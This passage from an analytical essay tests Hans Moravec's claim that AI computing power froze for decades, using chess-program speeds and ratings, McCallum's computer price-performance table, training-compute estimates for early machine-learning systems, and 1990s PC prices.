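| Bernstein's program | 1957 | IBM 704 | About 5 | Beginner |
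| Chess 4.0 | 1973 | Control Data 6400 | Up to 600 | About class C |
| Chess 4.6 and 4.7 | 1978 | Control Data Cyber 176 | 3,600 | 2040 |
| Belle, early version | 1978 | PDP-11 with chess circuits | 5,000 | Beat Chess 4.7 |
| Belle, later version | 1983 | PDP-11 with more chess circuits | 160,000 | 2363 in one tournament |
| Cray Blitz | Early 1980s | Cray supercomputer | – | Master |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | Workstation with 2 to 6 chess processors | 700,000 to 2 million | Over 2650 |
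| Deep Blue | 1996 | IBM parallel computer with 216 chess chips | 50 to 100 million | Lost 4–2 to Kasparov |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | IBM parallel computer with 480 chess chips | 100 to 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

The figure for Alex Bernstein's program is an estimate. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program considered the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four moves ahead, counting both players' moves. That gives 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions, which the program took about eight minutes to examine. According to *The history of computer chess part 4 Alex Bernstein continued*, Bernstein thought it played "a sort of respectable beginner's game", while Moravec wrote that it "played atrociously".

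The 1978 rating comes from *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020), which reports that the program's rating rose from 1936 to 2040 when it won all five games of a tournament in Minneapolis. The same page reports that it examined 2.5 million positions in three minutes, nearly four times the speed in the table. But the event program for the 1980 championship gives just over 700,000 positions in three minutes, or about 3,900 a second, which fits the table's figure.

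Sources also disagree about which program first reached master level. *Chess and Informatics* says Cray Blitz did, in 1981, while *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) names Belle. *Belle (chess machine)* adds that Belle won a $5,000 prize for the achievement in 1983.

Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips for Deep Thought and Deep Blue. He began as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, where he and his colleagues built Deep Thought's predecessor, ChipTest, in the mid-1980s. ChipTest combined a Sun-3 workstation with one custom chip and examined 50,000 positions a second. Many other AI researchers had the same 1-MIPS workstation. The custom chip, which sped up only chess, made it over ten times as fast at the game as the Cyber 176 had been.

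### How speed becomes strength

Nearly all of these programs follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program generates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores each final position, mostly by counting pieces, and works backward. Each earlier position gets the highest score among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The program then plays the move with the highest score.

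Depth is expensive. One move by one player is called a ply. With ten possible moves at each turn, four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to a million. Two improvements reduce the cost considerably, and Hsu gives figures for both:

- Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the choice. If a move loses the queen to one reply, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. With good ordering of the moves, this roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time.
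- Quiescence search continues past the fixed depth while pieces can still capture each other, so that the program doesn't stop to count in the middle of an exchange. It multiplies the number of positions by two to four, but one early test found it worth as much as four extra plies, which could multiply the number by a thousand.

If searching four plies deeper takes a thousand times as much computation, each extra ply takes between five and six times as much. Ken Thompson measured how much an extra ply improves play by having Belle play against itself. In 1982 he played 20-game matches between versions that differed by exactly one ply, at depths from three to eight. The deeper version gained an average of 246 rating points per ply. In 1983 he and his colleague Joe Condon ran a 300-game round robin between versions searching four to nine plies, and the average gain was 217 points per ply.

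*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) pointed out that 20 games are far too few to measure a difference between two versions. By its formula, a version that scores 15 out of 20 has a true scoring rate between 56% and 94%, with 95% confidence, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 to 480 points. The average over all the matches is more reliable, so Thompson's experiments are good evidence that depth adds strength but poor evidence on whether the gain shrinks at greater depths. Heinz tested this with 17,150 games by a commercial program, Fritz 6, at 5 to 12 plies, and found that the gain does shrink. As both sides searched deeper, the version with the extra ply won less often and drew more often.

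If each extra ply takes 5.6 times as much computation, Thompson's results imply that a tenfold increase in speed adds about 290 to 330 rating points. Deep Blue's designers expected only 200 when planning the machine, and Thompson and colleagues found 242 across programs from 1957 to 2019. Self-play probably exaggerates the gain because two copies of a program judge positions the same way, so the deeper one calculates everything the other does plus one more ply. A human opponent can win through plans that neither copy would consider.

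### Deep Blue in MIPS

To compare Deep Blue with ordinary computers, Moravec asked how fast a general-purpose machine would have to be to examine as many positions. He put the average chess program at 16,000 instructions per position:

200 million positions a second × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS

Both inputs are open to question. Hsu estimated that his chip did work that would take up to 40,000 instructions per position, which would raise the total to 8 million MIPS. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. At that speed, the total is 2 million MIPS with Moravec's instruction count and 5 million with Hsu's. Simpler programs needed far fewer instructions per position. The last version of the Northwestern program, running at 18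 million instructions a second, used about 4,600. Moravec's 3 million MIPS is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude, although he wrote that Deep Blue had 256 chess chips when it had 480.

Moravec used the result to support his estimate that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 million MIPS of computing power. Deep Blue had a thirtieth of that and played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

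Later software weakens the argument further. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program reached roughly Kasparov's level at the speed of a 486 personal computer from 1994. In such tests, as Hippke (2021) explains in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the experimenter calculates how many positions the old computer could have examined per move, then gives the program just enough time on a new computer to examine that many. A 486 at 100 megahertz executes at most 100 million instructions a second (100 MIPS), so by Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would have been using a millionth of his brain.

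### Would other fields have gained as much?

The long rise of chess programs is the best evidence for Moravec's view. On his chart, their rating rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of positions they could examine grew about ten-million-fold. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add about 1,700 points, close to the actual gain of 1,900. But this is a weak check, because the 242-point figure comes from much the same history.

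A better test is to run the same program on a faster computer, as the Northwestern team did in 1976. They ran their 1975 competition version, unchanged, on a more powerful Control Data machine. It entered the class B section of a California tournament and won all five games against players rated 1693 to 1784. Slate and Atkin, who had always maintained that the program was about class C, were as surprised as anybody. A player rated 1572 would have had less than one chance in 500 of winning all five games. However, Frey also writes that they estimated the program's rating at about 1800 early that year, and a player of that strength would have had about one chance in 15. Faster hardware probably helped, but five games are too few to establish how much.

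Speed also changed which methods worked. Until 1973 the Northwestern program, like Bernstein's, examined only a few promising moves in each position. Its programmers then switched to examining every move. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them calling this "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", but the new version won its first tournament within months. According to Hsu, early programs had tried to imitate human chess thinking, and the Northwestern program was the first to show that an emphasis on speed might be more fruitful. Moravec thought slow computers were preventing this kind of discovery in other fields.

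Speed alone was not enough to beat strong players, though. Levy won his bet in August 1978, beating the Northwestern program 4.5–1.5. Hsu considered Levy and Cray Blitz comparable in strength, but Levy beat it 4–0 in 1984 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. Kasparov did the same in 1996, winning the last two games of a match that was tied after four.

IBM's team more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but spent most of its time on chess knowledge. The number of features the program used to score positions rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine could also use a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. Hsu wrote that more software work could have made Deep Blue two to four times as fast, but the team preferred to use that time to improve its chess. Campbell and colleagues concluded that Deep Blue's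 success "was not the result of any one factor".

Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, which leaves 12% for other causes such as better algorithms. This supports Moravec less strongly than it seems to, for two reasons. They measured computing power in positions per second, so more efficient code counts as a faster computer. Software and hardware also improved over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from software. When the researchers compared changes between successive programs instead, computing power explained only 3% of the variation, and a tenfold increase added 93 rating points. That test is probably too strict, because programmers need time to make use of a new machine. The true share could be almost anywhere between 3% and 88%.

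The 486 test shows how much chess software has improved since Deep Blue. If the modern program needs 100 MIPS where Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 million, better software has cut the computing power required by a factor of about 30,000. Deep Fritz, which falls between the two, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 on a personal computer. It examined only 8 million positions a second, according to Fandom's *Deep Blue*, but searched 17 to 18 plies deep on average, while Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12.

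This favors McCarthy's belief that early computers were fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them. At 242 points per tenfold change in speed, slowing the modern program from 100 MIPS to 1 would lower its rating by about 500 points to near 2,300, which is still master level. The loss would probably be greater in practice, since Heinz found that each ply matters more at shallow depths. But programmers also needed fast computers to develop such a program. Heinz estimated that they have to play at least 1,000 games per match to detect small differences in playing strength reliably. At hours per game, that would have taken months on a PDP-10.

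There are also good reasons to doubt that vision or language would have followed the same curve. The rules of chess are exact, so a program can list every legal move and recognize a win when it finds one. On a faster computer, the same program can search deeper. Vision had no comparable brute-force method, as McCarthy objected in 1976.

Go suggests that even exact rules are not enough. Computing power explains only 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs since 1990. The programs improved markedly after 2006 with a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, and demand for large machines followed. The cost of Go hardware jumped in 2008, when the creators of one program combined the algorithm with supercomputers.

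Finally, much of the computing power in chess after 1980 was useless to anybody else. In the caption to *AI's Sudden Boil*, Moravec explained that his chart places special chess machines at the speed an ordinary computer would need to imitate them. He estimated that Deep Blue without its chess chips was a computer of about 1,000 MIPS. Special circuits worked unusually well for chess because its rules never change, so a design that took years was still useful when it was ready. A vision group that changed its method every year could not have relied on a circuit staying useful that long.

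The Cyber 176 is the fairest comparison because it was a general-purpose computer. It ran chess programs about 20 times as fast as a PDP-10, without having to be shared with many other users. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, that is worth a little over 300 points, roughly the difference between a good club player and an expert. With similar machines, other fields might have made similar gains where they already had a method that could use the speed, as in the early stages of vision and speech recognition.

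### Oil companies and intelligence agencies

Moravec named two less public exceptions, oil exploration and intelligence work, which he said had regular access to the largest computers because the return on investment was so high.

The economic argument is easy to confirm for oil. Companies send shock waves into the ground, record the echoes and use them to calculate the structure of the rock. Thompson and colleagues report that about 70% of wells succeed when companies use three-dimensional surveys, compared with 30 to 35% without them. A well on land costs $4.9 million to $8.3 million at recent prices, so avoiding a few dry ones could pay for a supercomputer. In the late 1970s, computers were still too slow to solve the full equations for complicated rock, but three-dimensional surveys had become possible by 1982.

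The records of the companies' computers are much sparser. Thompson and colleagues put ExxonMobil at about 79 billion arithmetic operations a second in 1998 and BP at about 100 billion in 1999, both after the freeze. They also give 75 billion for Chevron in 1991, but this is very unlikely to be correct, because no computer on the first worldwide ranking of supercomputers, in 1993, reached that speed on the ranking's test. At BP, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of offshore exploration wells, after adjusting for the growing difficulty of finding oil. The rise was 22 points in a stricter analysis that compared successive changes. Most of this computing was physics rather than AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI programs could have done with the same machines.

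Moravec's examples of intelligence work were the analysis of satellite images and "other kinds of spying", and he called the details "closely held secrets". He gave no machine, date or result that would let anyone check the claim.

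## How flat the freeze was: hardware records and training-compute estimates

Nearly all the speeds given so far for AI computers are Moravec's own, but they can be checked against two independent datasets. The first covers the speeds and prices of computers in general. It shows that the machines AI laboratories used got much faster until the mid-1970s, then stayed at about the same speed for a decade. The second covers estimates of the number of operations used to train learning programs. A single trend line through those estimates shows no freeze, but the individual systems show a flat stretch from 1960 to 1987.

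### The AI machines in McCallum's table

In *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, McCallum rates about 460 computers on a scale where the VAX-11/780 is 1. The selection here covers the main machines that AI laboratories used, plus two of the fastest scientific computers for comparison.

| Computer | Year | Speed (VAX = 1) | Price | Speed per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 0.006 | $1,711,000 | 0.004 |
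| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 0.067 | $2,315,000 | 0.03 |
| DEC PDP-1 | 1960 | 0.003 | $542,000 | 0.006 |
| IBM 7094 | 1962 | 0.13 | $2,568,000 | 0.05 |
| PDP-10 (KA10) | 1968 | 0.20 | $500,000 | 0.4 |
| PDP-10 (KI10) | 1972 | 0.60 | $750,000 | 0.8 |
| PDP-10 (KL10) | 1975 | 1.47 | $900,000 | 1.6 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1979 | 1.00 | $500,000 | 2.0 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1985 | 1.00 | $145,000 | 6.9 |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 5.4 | $1,000,000 | 5.4 |
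| Cray-1 | 1978 | 86 | $8,000,000 | 11 |

The speed of the AI machines rose 22-fold between 1959 and 1975, then did not rise over the next ten years. The plateau therefore started about 15 years later than Moravec said.

Researchers at an individual laboratory would have seen this differently, because they kept each computer for years. Stanford's researchers stayed at about 0.2 with the KA10, then jumped in one step to about 1.5 with the KL10 and stayed there.

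The figures for the oldest machines are the least certain. For computers built before 1965, McCallum used Knight's ratings from the 1960s and counted a million of Knight's operations per second as one VAX. Some IBM computers of 1965 to 1972 have both a Knight rating and a later one, which gives a rough test of this conversion. The two ratings agree within a factor of two for the larger models, but Knight's is lower by a factor of two to four for two of the smallest. If Knight's rating for the 7090 is also four times too low, the 7090 was about a quarter as fast as a VAX, and the gain in speed by 1985 was fourfold instead of 15-fold.

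Some of the early prices are also estimates. The UNIVAC I's listed price of $900,000 is exactly 36 times its monthly rent of $25,000, and the 7090's price is within 1% of 36 times its own monthly rent. The CDC 6600's listed price of $1 million is probably too low, because it is less than half the price of the much slower IBM 7094.

The supercomputers' lead over the AI machines depends on the program. The Cray-1's rating of 86 comes from a test that solves systems of linear equations. The Cray-1 performed 12 million floating-point operations per second on this test, and the VAX performed 0.14 million. A vision program might have sped up nearly that much on the Cray-1, but a LISP program far less.

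Even so, AI researchers clearly fell behind the users of the fastest computers. In 1959 no computer in the table was faster than the 7090, which MIT's AI researchers used a few years later. The KA10 of 1968 was about 1/27 as fast as the CDC 6600, which was already four years old.

### Where a 240-fold improvement went

The identity behind dilution makes it possible to divide the improvement between faster machines and cheaper ones. From the IBM 7090 of 1959 to the VAX-11/780 at its 1985 price:

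speed: 1.00 ÷ 0.0665 = 15 times as fast

price: $2,314,761 ÷ $145,000 = 16 times as cheap

price-performance: 15 × 16 = 240 times as good

So AI researchers took about half of the improvement as speed and half as lower prices, counting in doublings (about four of each). Moravec's account would have nearly all of it going into lower prices. His description fits the second part of the period much better:

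| Period | Price-performance | Speed | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM 7090 (1959) to KL10 (1975) | 57 times as good | 22 times as fast | 2.6 times as cheap |
| KL10 (1975) to VAX-11/780 (1985) | 4.2 times as good | A third slower | 6.2 times as cheap |

Even the small drop in speed after 1975 is doubtful. A second set of ratings in McCallum's table, from 1980, puts the KL10 and the VAX almost exactly level.

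These prices are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose about 3.7-fold between 1959 and 1985, so the real price of an AI machine fell nearly 60-fold, and cheaper machines' share of the split is somewhat larger.

A 240-fold improvement is still far less than Moravec's trend for computing in general. Doubling every two years until 1980 and every 18 months after that would have made computers about 15,000 times as cost-effective between 1959 and 1985. Most of the difference comes from which computers are compared. In 1984 the first Macintosh cost $2,500 and had half the speed of a VAX. It gave about 7,000 times as much speed per dollar as the 7090, which is close to one doubling every two years for 25 years. By the mid-1980s, a laboratory had to buy very small computers to benefit from the trend.

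AI researchers did this when they moved to workstations. McCallum has no entry for the Sun-3, but Moravec put it at about $10,000 and 1 MIPS. Price-performance therefore improved about 3,500-fold from the 7090 to the Sun-3. Speed had still risen only by a factor of 15, while price had fallen by a factor of 230, so two thirds of the doublings in price-performance came from lower prices.

Laboratories could have bought faster machines instead. In 1985 DEC's VAX 8650 was seven times as fast as the VAX-11/780 and cost $400,000, less than half what a KL10 had cost ten years earlier. For $2.15 million, a little less than the price of a 7090, a laboratory could have bought an Amdahl 5860 mainframe with a speed of 10. The plateau after 1975 therefore happened because each group had less to spend on a computer, or preferred several small computers to one large one, and not because the market lacked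 faster machines.

### Where Moravec's figures don't fit

Moravec's ratings agree well with McCallum's for the later machines. Moravec gave the KL10 1.5 MIPS and the VAX 1, while McCallum gave them 1.47 and 1.00. Moravec's ratings are more generous for older machines, and increasingly so with age.

Moravec rated the PDP-10s of the 1970s at just under 1 MIPS. McCallum rates two PDP-10 models, the KA10 and the KI10, at 0.20 and 0.60 MIPS. The KA10 had a 1 MHz clock, so Moravec's figure may be its peak speed rather than its average. By McCallum's ratings, Stanford's upgrade to a KL10 was a sevenfold gain in speed, much larger than Moravec's figures imply. The 1980 ratings give a fivefold gain, which is what McCarthy had assumed in 1976.

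The largest discrepancy is for the IBM 704, which Moravec credited with "a good fraction of a MIPS". On McCallum's scale it had less than a hundredth of the speed of a VAX. Knight's rating may be too harsh, so a simpler test is to count additions. Moravec (2003) described an instruction as work "like adding two 10-digit numbers", and the 704's 36-bit words were long enough for such numbers. The 704 took 24 microseconds for an addition:

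1,000,000 ÷ 24 = about 42,000 additions a second, or 0.04 MIPS

That is several times better than Knight's rating, but only a twenty-fourth of a MIPS. Moravec also credited the PDP-1 with a good fraction of a MIPS, but it took 10 microseconds to add two numbers, and its 18-bit words could hold only five-digit numbers, so its speed by his own definition was less than 0.05 MIPS.

Moravec's chart of AI computers is more accurate here than his text, since it starts at about 0.1 MIPS and reaches 1 MIPS only around 1960. But McCallum's figures suggest that AI machines did not reach 1 MIPS until the 1970s.

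Neither of Moravec's prices for the 1960s fits well. The "few million dollars" in his 1998 paper fits the 7090 and 7094, but the PDP-1, one of his own examples, cost only about half a million. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) instead describes a $10 million machine with a good fraction of a MIPS. That is a fair description of IBM's Stretch, which had about half the speed of a VAX and is the only 1960s computer McCallum lists near that price, but not of the computers at MIT or Stanford.

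Moravec's figure of $100,000 for a VAX is somewhat low for the early 1980s. McCallum lists the VAX-11/780 at $500,000 in 1979, $184,000 in 1983 and $145,000 in 1985. In 1983, a group with $100,000 could have bought the smaller VAX-11/750, which was two thirds as fast and sold for $84,900.

Nearly all of Moravec's speed errors make the early machines look faster than they were, which flattens the curve. By McCallum's ratings, a 1-MIPS workstation was about 15 times as fast as a 7090 and 160 times as fast as a 704. This is a large correction to the claim of a thirty-year freeze, but small compared with the hundred-thousandfold improvement that Moravec contrasted with the freeze.

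### One user's share of a PDP-10

Comparing machine speeds also leaves out the computing power researchers gained when they stopped sharing computers. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many heavy programs typically ran at once on an AI laboratory's PDP-10, so estimating this gain requires an assumption. Stanford's PDP-10 had more than 100 users, but only some would have needed the processor at the same moment. Five to ten competing programs is a reasonable guess for a working day.

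If the computer divides its time equally and wastes none of it switching between programs, each program gets:

| Computer | Running alone | Sharing with 4 others | Sharing with 9 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM 7094 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| PDP-10 (KA10) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| PDP-10 (KL10) | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sun-3, by Moravec's rating | 1.00 | – | – |

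A researcher who moved from a KA10 with ten active programs to her own Sun-3 gained a factor of 50 in computing power. The gain from an equally busy KL10 was a factor of 7. The manufacturer MIPS rated the Sun-3 two to four times as high as Moravec did, which would make both gains larger. The true gains were probably larger also because a busy PDP-10 spent time moving programs between memory and disk.

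For ordinary daytime work, there was hardly a freeze. The share of a computer that one program received grew throughout the period, even in the decade after 1975, when machine speeds were flat.

The correction does not apply to people who worked at night. Moravec's robot program ran on a nearly idle KL10, and by McCallum's and Moravec's figures it would have been a third slower on a Sun-3. For programs that already needed a whole computer and had to answer quickly, Moravec's description of the freeze still held in 1985.

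A program that could run for days fared better. In four hours with a KL10 to itself, it could execute about 21 billion VAX-equivalent instructions. A Sun-3 running around the clock could execute 86 billion a day, four times as many, and its owner could run it like this every day without asking permission. Total computing per researcher therefore kept rising even where the speed of a single program did not.

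### Training compute from 1952 to 2010

The second dataset measures totals of this kind. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to train notable machine-learning systems. Where a publication did not report the number, they worked it out from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. They counted only the final training run, because papers seldom report the failed and exploratory runs before it.

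"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" includes 19 systems from before 2010. In the best-fitting trend, their training compute doubled every 21 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 29 months, and the trend accounted for 77% of the variation. The paper's abstract rounds the doubling time to 20 months, and its conclusion gives 18. The ten systems that had set a new record for training compute gave a similar doubling time of 20 months. The paper also cites an earlier OpenAI analysis that found a doubling time of about two years in older systems.

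Over the thirty years of the claimed freeze, this trend implies:

360 months ÷ 21.3 months = 16.9 doublings, or a factor of about 120,000

This factor is close to the hundred-thousandfold growth that Moravec gave for computing in general, and it is inconsistent with a freeze. Even at the slow end of the confidence interval, the factor is about 5,000.

But a straight line through six decades of data cannot show a flat stretch in the middle, even if there was one. The individual systems are more informative. Epoch AI, a research organization that now maintains and extends the dataset, has estimates for these systems among others:

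| System | Date | Training operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | 690,000 |
| Pandemonium (Morse code) | February 1959 | 600 million |
| Samuel's checkers program | July 1959 | 430 million |
| Perceptron | March 1960 | 720 million |
| ADALINE | June 1960 | 6,600 |
| Print-recognition program (IBM) | 1963 | 22 million |
| Speaker-verification system (IBM) | 1966 | 110 million |
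| Cognitron | 1975 | 5.2 million |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | 270 million |
| ASE+ACE | 1983 | 320 million |
| Back-propagation | October 1986 | 670 million |
| NetTalk | June 1987 | 28 billion |
| Zip CNN | December 1989 | 1.5 trillion |
| TD-Gammon | May 1992 | 18 trillion |

For 27 years, no AI system with a training-compute estimate used more operations in training than the Perceptron of 1960, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns. Then NetTalk, which learned to pronounce English text, used about 40 times as many as the Perceptron. Two and a half years later, Zip CNN, which read handwritten digits, used 2,000 times as many as the Perceptron, and by 1992 the backgammon program TD-Gammon had used 25,000 times as many.

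These points look much more like Moravec's chart than a steady doubling. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line that gives about 700,000 operations for 1960, a thousandth of the Perceptron's total, and about 17 billion for 1986, some 26 times the total for that year's back-propagation experiment. The early systems lie far above the line and those of the mid-1980s well below it, as a long plateau followed by a steep rise would produce.

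The pattern holds despite the uncertainty of the estimates. Epoch AI labels its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If the Perceptron's figure were 30 times too low, NetTalk would have used barely more training compute than the Perceptron. But Zip CNN would still have set a clear record, even if its own figure were 30 times too high as well.

The small number of systems is a more serious problem. The table has only three training-compute estimates between 1967 and July 1986, and two more from later in 1986. It lists nine other systems from those two decades without estimates. If someone found the records of a single large experiment from 1974, it would split the plateau in two.

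### Why the two records disagree

The two datasets can disagree and both be right because they measure different things. McCallum's speeds are for the ordinary machines of AI laboratories, while Sevilla and colleagues chose systems that were influential or advanced the state of the art, and these may have run on better computers than most. Which dataset is more relevant depends on whether progress follows the typical researcher's machine or the largest one available, which Hanson and Moravec (1998) debated.

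The training-compute data also leaves out most AI work from 1960 to 1990, when learning was a minor part of the field. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has a learning component and was actually trained, which excludes expert systems with handwritten rules, theorem provers and the Stanford Cart's obstacle avoidance. Deep Blue is in the table, but with no figure for training compute.

Finally, the total number of operations can grow enormously without a faster computer if the first runs were short. For example, the fitted trend gives 700,000 operations for 1960, which would have taken an IBM 704 about 16 seconds, counting each as one addition. For 1990 it gives about 80 billion, which a VAX could perform in a week at the speed it reached on linear equations. The VAX is only about three times as fast at arithmetic as the 704, and nearly all the rest of the growth comes from running it for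 longer.

The same arithmetic shows that slow computers cannot be the main reason for the plateau in the individual systems. A VAX could have performed the Perceptron's 720 million operations in under an hour and a half, and NetTalk's 28 billion in a little over two days. Researchers with VAXes therefore had enough computing power to train something like NetTalk around 1980, but they lacked a widely known method for training networks with several layers. Back-propagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, became well known only through the papers of 1986, and the first system to break the record appeared the following year.

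This fits McCarthy's view of the freeze better than Moravec's, at least for neural networks. But once researchers had the method, they reached the limits of the hardware within three years. Training Zip CNN would have taken four months on a VAX, and training TD-Gammon about four years.

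## Around 1990: machine prices stop falling and speed starts to rise

Moravec briefly attributes the end of the freeze to a price floor. In 1990 a low-end personal computer (PC) delivered 1 MIPS for $1,000, and Moravec writes that "there was no need to go any lower". An even cheaper computer was hardly worth having, so buyers began to use gains in price-performance to get faster machines rather than cheaper ones.

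The later rows of McCallum's table show the change. The last column divides speed by price.

| Computer | Year | Speed (VAX = 1) | Price | Speed per $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dell 386-16 | 1987 | 2.15 | $4,499 | 0.5 |
| Sun SPARCstation 1 | 1989 | 10 | $8,995 | 1.1 |
| Dell 425E | 1990 | 8.7 | $7,899 | 1.1 |
| Dell 433P | 1991 | 11.1 | $2,999 | 3.7 |
| Dell XPS-P60 | 1993 | 62 | $2,999 | 21 |
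| Dell XPS-P133c | 1995 | 140 | $2,699 | 52 |
| Dell XPS D266 | 1997 | 354 | $2,499 | 142 |
| Dell XPS T | 1999 | 1,182 | $1,599 | 739 |

From 1991 to 1995:

speed: 140 ÷ 11.1 = 12.6 times as fast

price: $2,999 ÷ $2,699 = 1.1 times as cheap

A 12.6-fold rise in 48 months is about 3.7 doublings, or one every 13 months. That is close to the yearly doubling that Moravec claimed, and nearly all of the improvement went into speed. In the previous six years, price had fallen by a larger factor than speed had risen. A laboratory that replaced a VAX-11/780, at its 1985 price, with a Dell 433P in 1991 got a machine 11 times as fast for 1/48 of the price.

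The 13-month figure depends on the years chosen. Speed rose 5.6-fold between 1991 and 1993, when Intel's Pentium processor replaced the 486, and then took four years to rise by about the same factor again. From 1991 to 1999 it doubled about every 14 months, while the price fell by almost half.

McCallum also changed benchmarks between the 1991 and 1993 machines, but this doesn't explain the jump, because the workstations with scores on both benchmarks rate at most about a sixth lower on the newer one.

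### 1990 or earlier?

Laboratories that bought new workstations had machines well above 1 MIPS before 1990. In 1989, the SPARCstation 1 was ten times as fast as a VAX and cost slightly less than the $10,000 that a Sun-3 had cost. Even a PC was twice as fast as a VAX by 1987. Moravec himself mentions in his paper that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS at the close of the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a freeze that lasted until 1990. But laboratories kept their computers for years, so the typical machine in use may still have been near 1 MIPS.

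The apparent speed of the recovery also depends on the starting point. McCallum lists a 1998 Dell with a speed of 498, close to Moravec's figure of 500 MIPS for that year, but it cost $3,500. So Moravec's rate comes from comparing a $1,000 PC with a computer several times as expensive. From the SPARCstation 1 in 1989 to 1998, speed rose 50-fold, a doubling every 19 months.

Moravec's figure of $1,000 per MIPS is about right. The SPARCstation 1 and the 1990 Dell both cost roughly $900 per unit of speed. But buyers paid $8,000 or $9,000 for a whole machine with nine or ten units, and McCallum lists no $1,000 computer with a speed of 1 that year. The cheapest research machines probably cost closer to $3,000, and Moravec wrote that much of the work in the 1990s used PCs costing "a few thousand dollars".

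### How firm the floor was

Computer parts got cheaper in the 1990s. *End-user Pentium and SIMM prices in the 1990s* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that the British retail price of a given Intel processor fell by around 30% a year. But the prices of whole computers fluctuated without falling consistently during the decade, according to an earlier post on the same blog, which collects the prices of 500 PCs from advertisements in the American magazine *BYTE*. Inflation did lower these prices by 30% in real terms.

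The same post says that when the cheapest PCs in British shops fell to £1,000, the shops added a printer and kept charging about £1,000, because families were willing to pay that much. This was a price floor, though for households rather than laboratories. It ended when a printer no longer cost enough to make up the difference between the PC's price and £1,000.

A much larger dataset fits the idea of a floor less neatly. *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000) analyzed 9,042 PC models from 1976 to 1999. The average price rose until about 1989 and then began to fall, around the time Moravec's AI machines stopped getting cheaper. Part of this change comes from the data, because the prices before 1989 are mostly what buyers paid, while those from 1989 on are list prices, which the big brands cut sharply in 1992 to match cheaper competitors.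 Still, PCs were available for under $1,000 by the end of the 1990s.

Average clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, rose by about 27% a year throughout those 24 years, so PC buyers had no freeze. In McCallum's table, an Apple II cost $1,445 in 1978 and had a speed of 0.023 by his estimate. A Macintosh cost $2,500 in 1984 and had a speed of 0.5, and the 1991 Dell cost $2,999 and had a speed of 11. Speed rose nearly 500-fold in 13 years, while the price doubled. Nobody seems to have compiled similar records for another university subject with a budget like AI's, so PC buyers are the best available comparison. They had even less to spend on a computer than AI researchers did, but they stayed with one kind of machine, and its speed kept rising.

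Gordon Bell, the DEC engineer, later built a theory around this pattern. *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (2007) divides computers into classes by price. Better technology can make a machine faster at the same price, or it can create a new class that does the old work for less. In slides for a talk, Bell lists a new class for each decade:

| Decade | New class | Typical price |
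| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | Mainframes | Millions of dollars |
| 1970s | Minicomputers | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 1980s | Workstations and PCs | $10,000 |
| 1990s | PCs | $1,000 |
| 2000s | Handheld computers and cellphones | Hundreds of dollars |

AI researchers moved down this list for three decades and stopped at the PC, although cheaper processors were available. *Fundamentals of Computer Design*, the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook, reports that a chip executing 50 million instructions per second (50 MIPS) cost under $10 by about 2001. A researcher content with 1 MIPS could have kept saving money. Researchers stopped at the lowest price they found useful, which was well above the lowest price on the market.

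PC prices may also have stopped falling because the processor made up only a small part of them. In *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily* (1995), the chip analyst Linley Gwennap reports that Intel's 486 processors cost about $1,000 each in 1989 and less than $500 by 1991. The processor therefore accounted for at most a sixth of the Dell 433P's $2,999 price. The rest covered memory, a disk, a case, assembly and profit. Accepting half the speed would have saved a buyer only a few hundred dollars, which was rarely worth it.

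### Faster microprocessors

Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, were also improving unusually fast. Hennessy and Patterson give these growth rates:

| Computers | Growth in speed per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainframes and minicomputers, 1970s | 25–30% | About 3 years |
| Microprocessors until the mid-1980s | 35% | 28 months |
| Microprocessors from the mid-1980s | 58% | 18 months |

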